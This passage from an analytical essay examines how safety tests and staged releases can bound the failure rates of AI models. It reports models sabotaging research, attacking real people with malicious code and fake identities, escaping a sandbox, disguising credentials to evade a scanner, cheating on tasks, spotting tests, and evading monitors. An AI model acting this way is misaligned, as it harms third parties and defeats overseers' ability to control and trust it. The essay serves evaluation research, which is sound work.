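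The tests that do take place often find no bad behavior. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company and has the opportunity to sabotage safety research. Pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 never did so unprompted. If each scenario ran once, the upper bound on the rate is about 1%, and AISI says the result isn't enough to conclude that models will never undermine safety work. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that it replayed 9,000 randomly chosen coding queries from its internal use and found no sabotage, which gives an upper bound of about one in 3,000.

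AISI also started some runs partway through, after another model had begun the sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. These runs measure how often a model continues sabotage already under way, but not how often it would begin sabotage itself.

### Ten runs out of 122

Small tests can still reveal common failures. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. Even if nothing had gone wrong, 122 runs could not have ruled out a failure rate of about 2.5%.

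Nine of the ten runs came from Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total, and the tenth came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35. The other five models took no such action in a combined 44 runs, or about nine each if AISI divided them evenly. Nine runs without the action are consistent with a rate of up to 28%, which is higher than the 21% for Mythos 5, so the test can't show that any one of those five models is safer than Mythos 5.

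The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages inviting others to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. One failure may therefore have helped cause others, so an ordinary confidence interval around 10 in 122 would be too narrow.

AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents open internet access. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt made the task appear to have no solution within the rules. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other conditions.

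A failure that occurs in a fifth of runs takes only about 13 runs to detect, if someone creates the right situation and looks for the right behaviour. AISI was measuring hacking ability, and it discovered the attacks because its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff reviewed all 122 runs only after that.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking tasks, with two to five runs of each, to see whether the behaviour was confined to one exercise. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

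| Model | Runs | Share that attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The figure for Mythos 5.1 represents a single run, with a 95% interval from about 0.01% to 1.8%. The low rates are also hard to interpret for reasons unrelated to sample size. The newer Claude models suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether the models became safer or just better at recognising the test. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so its rate might rise if the attack were easier.

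### Why long agent runs are the hardest case

Long runs are expensive. In the simulated tasks, 153 of the 200 runs with Opus 4.8 reached the limit of one million tokens of context before the limit on turns. Suppose a run has 150 turns, its text grows evenly to a million tokens, and the model rereads everything at each turn. The model would read about 75 million tokens, which would cost $300 at Claude Opus 5.5's input price. If the provider charged a tenth as much for text it had already processed, reading alone would still cost $30, three times the $10 per run assumed in the earlier table. The 3 million runs needed to detect a one-in-a-million failure would cost $90 million, not counting the models that simulate the tools and grade the results.

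Stopping runs early saves money but can hide failures. Järviniemi and colleagues think the 8% for Opus 4.8 might have been higher if its runs had continued. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that took an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A test that ended every run after 50 minutes would have missed the escape.

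Testers cannot replace long runs with many short ones, because the risk per action can grow during a run. If the chance of failure stayed at one in a million for every action, 1,000 runs of ten actions would give as much information as a single run of 10,000. But OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that a series of acceptable steps could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved.

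Some agent runs last for days, which rules out many of the methods that reduce the number of samples needed. A tester can draw plain samples in parallel, but many of these methods work in rounds, and each round has to wait for the previous one. Iterative unalignment, for example, trains its proposal model over 300 rounds, which would take 300 days if each agent run took a day.

With so few runs on the longest tasks, a handful of grading decisions can determine the result. This happened when METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallowed. Counting those attempts as failures gave a horizon of about 11 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. When METR discarded them, several of the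 long tasks had no data left, and the 95% interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. This experiment measured ability, but a failure rate estimated from a few long runs would depend just as heavily on how those runs were graded.

Developers also keep changing a model until shortly before release. Apollo received its two versions of Opus 4.6 two days apart. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had to use the released Claude Opus 4.5 for one comparison because the pre-release version had availability problems. If a tester has 300 clean runs but 200 come from an older version, only 100 apply directly to the released model, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 3%. Runs this long are also far too long to reweight to fit the new model using importance sampling.

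### More prompts or more samples of each

When runs are scarce, the tester has to decide how to divide them. Suppose 1% of prompts lead to a failure 1% of the time and the rest never do, and the budget is 10,000 samples. With m prompts and k samples of each, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − [1 − 0.01 × (1 − 0.99^k)]^m

| Prompts | Samples of each | Chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
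| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 62% |
| 100 | 100 | 47% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1% |

In every row, the expected number of failures is one, but a test of only a few prompts usually includes no bad prompts. Taking ten samples of each prompt barely lowers the chance of detecting a failure, because a second failure on the same prompt is still unlikely.

This comparison assumes that new prompts are free. For agents, a new prompt may require a new environment with its own files, tools and simulated users. If adding a prompt costs C and each sample costs c, the number of samples per prompt that gives the most precise estimate of the population rate is

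k = √[(C / c) × (W / B)]

W is the average of p(1 − p) over the prompts, where p is the per-prompt probability. It measures the randomness that remains when the prompt is fixed. B is the variance of p across prompts. In the example, W/B is 100, so the best choice is ten samples per prompt if a new prompt takes as many resources as a sample, and 100 if it takes a hundred times as many. A tester doesn't know W or B in advance and would have to guess them from a pilot test.

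Running each scenario more than once also makes an upper bound on the failure rate harder to interpret. The 300 runs without a failure with Opus 5.5 covered 100 scenarios three times each. If failures occur at random, regardless of the scenario, the bound is 1%. If each scenario either always causes a failure or never does, the repeats add no information and the bound is 3%.

Deep sampling is right when the tester cares about one particular prompt, such as a request that an attacker keeps resending or the instructions a company gives an agent every night for thousands of customers. Testing a fix also requires many samples of the prompt that caused the failure, because a broad test would rarely show that failure before or after the fix. AISI's 122 runs sampled a single exercise deeply, on two simulated networks. They revealed a great deal about that exercise, but the 100 new scenarios were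 needed to show that the problem was wider.

### Releasing a model in stages

OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer should begin with limited use, watch it closely and be ready to withdraw the model. Its evidence comes from a model built to work alone for very long periods, which some OpenAI staff used before any public release. The model misbehaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had missed. In one case, it was told to post some benchmark results only on Slack, but it got around the sandbox and posted them publicly on GitHub, following the benchmark's instructions. In another, it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner.

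OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to keep following instructions in long runs and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. The company then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

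This is good evidence that monitoring a model in use can reveal failures that testing misses. The evidence that the repairs worked is weaker. The replays used the kinds of situation that had prompted the new safeguards, and OpenAI doesn't state how many runs followed, so readers can't use the weeks without reported failures to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's internal monitoring had surfaced incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol and that the misbehaviour was fairly obvious. It would worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR says a traditional evaluation before release can't settle whether they have, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

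The size of each stage determines how many failures can happen before anyone reacts. Suppose a monitor that would catch any failure finds none in one stage. A failure rate just under the rule-of-three bound would then produce about 30 failures in the next stage if it has ten times as many runs, or about six if it has twice as many.

Monitors also miss some failures. A monitor that catches a share s of failures will miss an average of (1 − s)/s before it first catches one. That is about one missed failure for every nine models monitored if it catches 90% of failures, and four per model if it catches 20%.

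GPT-5.6 also began as a limited preview, though at the US government's request. A small group of trusted partners used the model while testing continued, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before the general release. Such a preview can reveal accidents in ordinary work, but it gives less evidence about deliberate misuse because the people most likely to attempt it are unlikely to be trusted partners.

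### When one failure is too many

Staged release works for harm that adds up over many small failures, because the developer can stop after the first few, but it doesn't protect against a first failure that does all the damage. OpenAI's example shows how hard it can be to undo an action. The company quickly closed the model's public post about a faster way to train a small model, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it. If the post had contained something dangerous, closing it would not have removed the copies.

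Irreversible failures should be judged by the chance of even one over the model's whole period of use. Keeping that chance below 1% over a billion runs requires a failure rate below one in 100 billion, and showing this by plain sampling would take 300 billion runs without a failure. Limited use also carries some risk, since 100,000 internal runs have a 1% chance of including a failure if the rate is one in 10 million.

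A barrier such as a sandbox can lower the risk without changing the model. Suppose a model attempts something catastrophic once in a million runs and its sandbox fails to stop one attempt in a thousand. The combined rate is one in a billion only if the sandbox is no more likely to fail when the model is misbehaving, and that assumption breaks if the model spends an hour searching for a weakness.

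OpenAI accepts part of the objection. Its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable. The company's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level in August 2026, it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

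The objection also applies to testing before release. AISI's agents targeted real people during an evaluation, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. Its follow-up avoided this danger by simulating every tool, with no internet access. But in 89% of runs, Astra wrote in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated, so it may have behaved differently than it would with real tools.

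A model could also deliberately limit how often it acts harmfully. Souly and colleagues note that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that it won't be caught. Anthropic tried to measure whether Opus 4.6 could take harmful actions so rarely that tests would miss them, yet still succeed at them in real use. It concluded that the test had failed to show the model's full ability, which reduced confidence in the result, and it had no alternative test ready.

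### Evidence that could decide the question

For each serious failure found in use, the developer could put the same version of the model in similar situations and count how many runs it takes for the failure to reappear. Testers could have found a failure that reappears within a few hundred runs by trying the right situation before release, but only monitoring could have found one that takes millions. In AISI's follow-up, which is close to this experiment, Mythos 5 attempted the attack in 60% of runs, so three runs chosen at random would have had about a 94% chance of including at least one attempt.

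That result favours better testing, but failures that surface within weeks are likely to be the common ones. A fair comparison would have to continue for years and include failures that first appeared after hundreds of millions of runs.

Whether limited use is safe enough depends on what share of harmful actions the monitor stops before they take effect. A developer can estimate this by planting failures. If the monitor stopped 300 out of 300, its miss rate would be below 1% with 95% confidence, provided real failures were no harder to recognise. The developer would also have to publish the number of monitored runs, the number of incidents the monitor stopped in time, and the number that staff noticed only afterwards. OpenAI's July account includes none of these figures. Even with all of them, the evidence would come from planted failures and survivable real ones, and a monitor that stops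 those might still miss an irreversible one.
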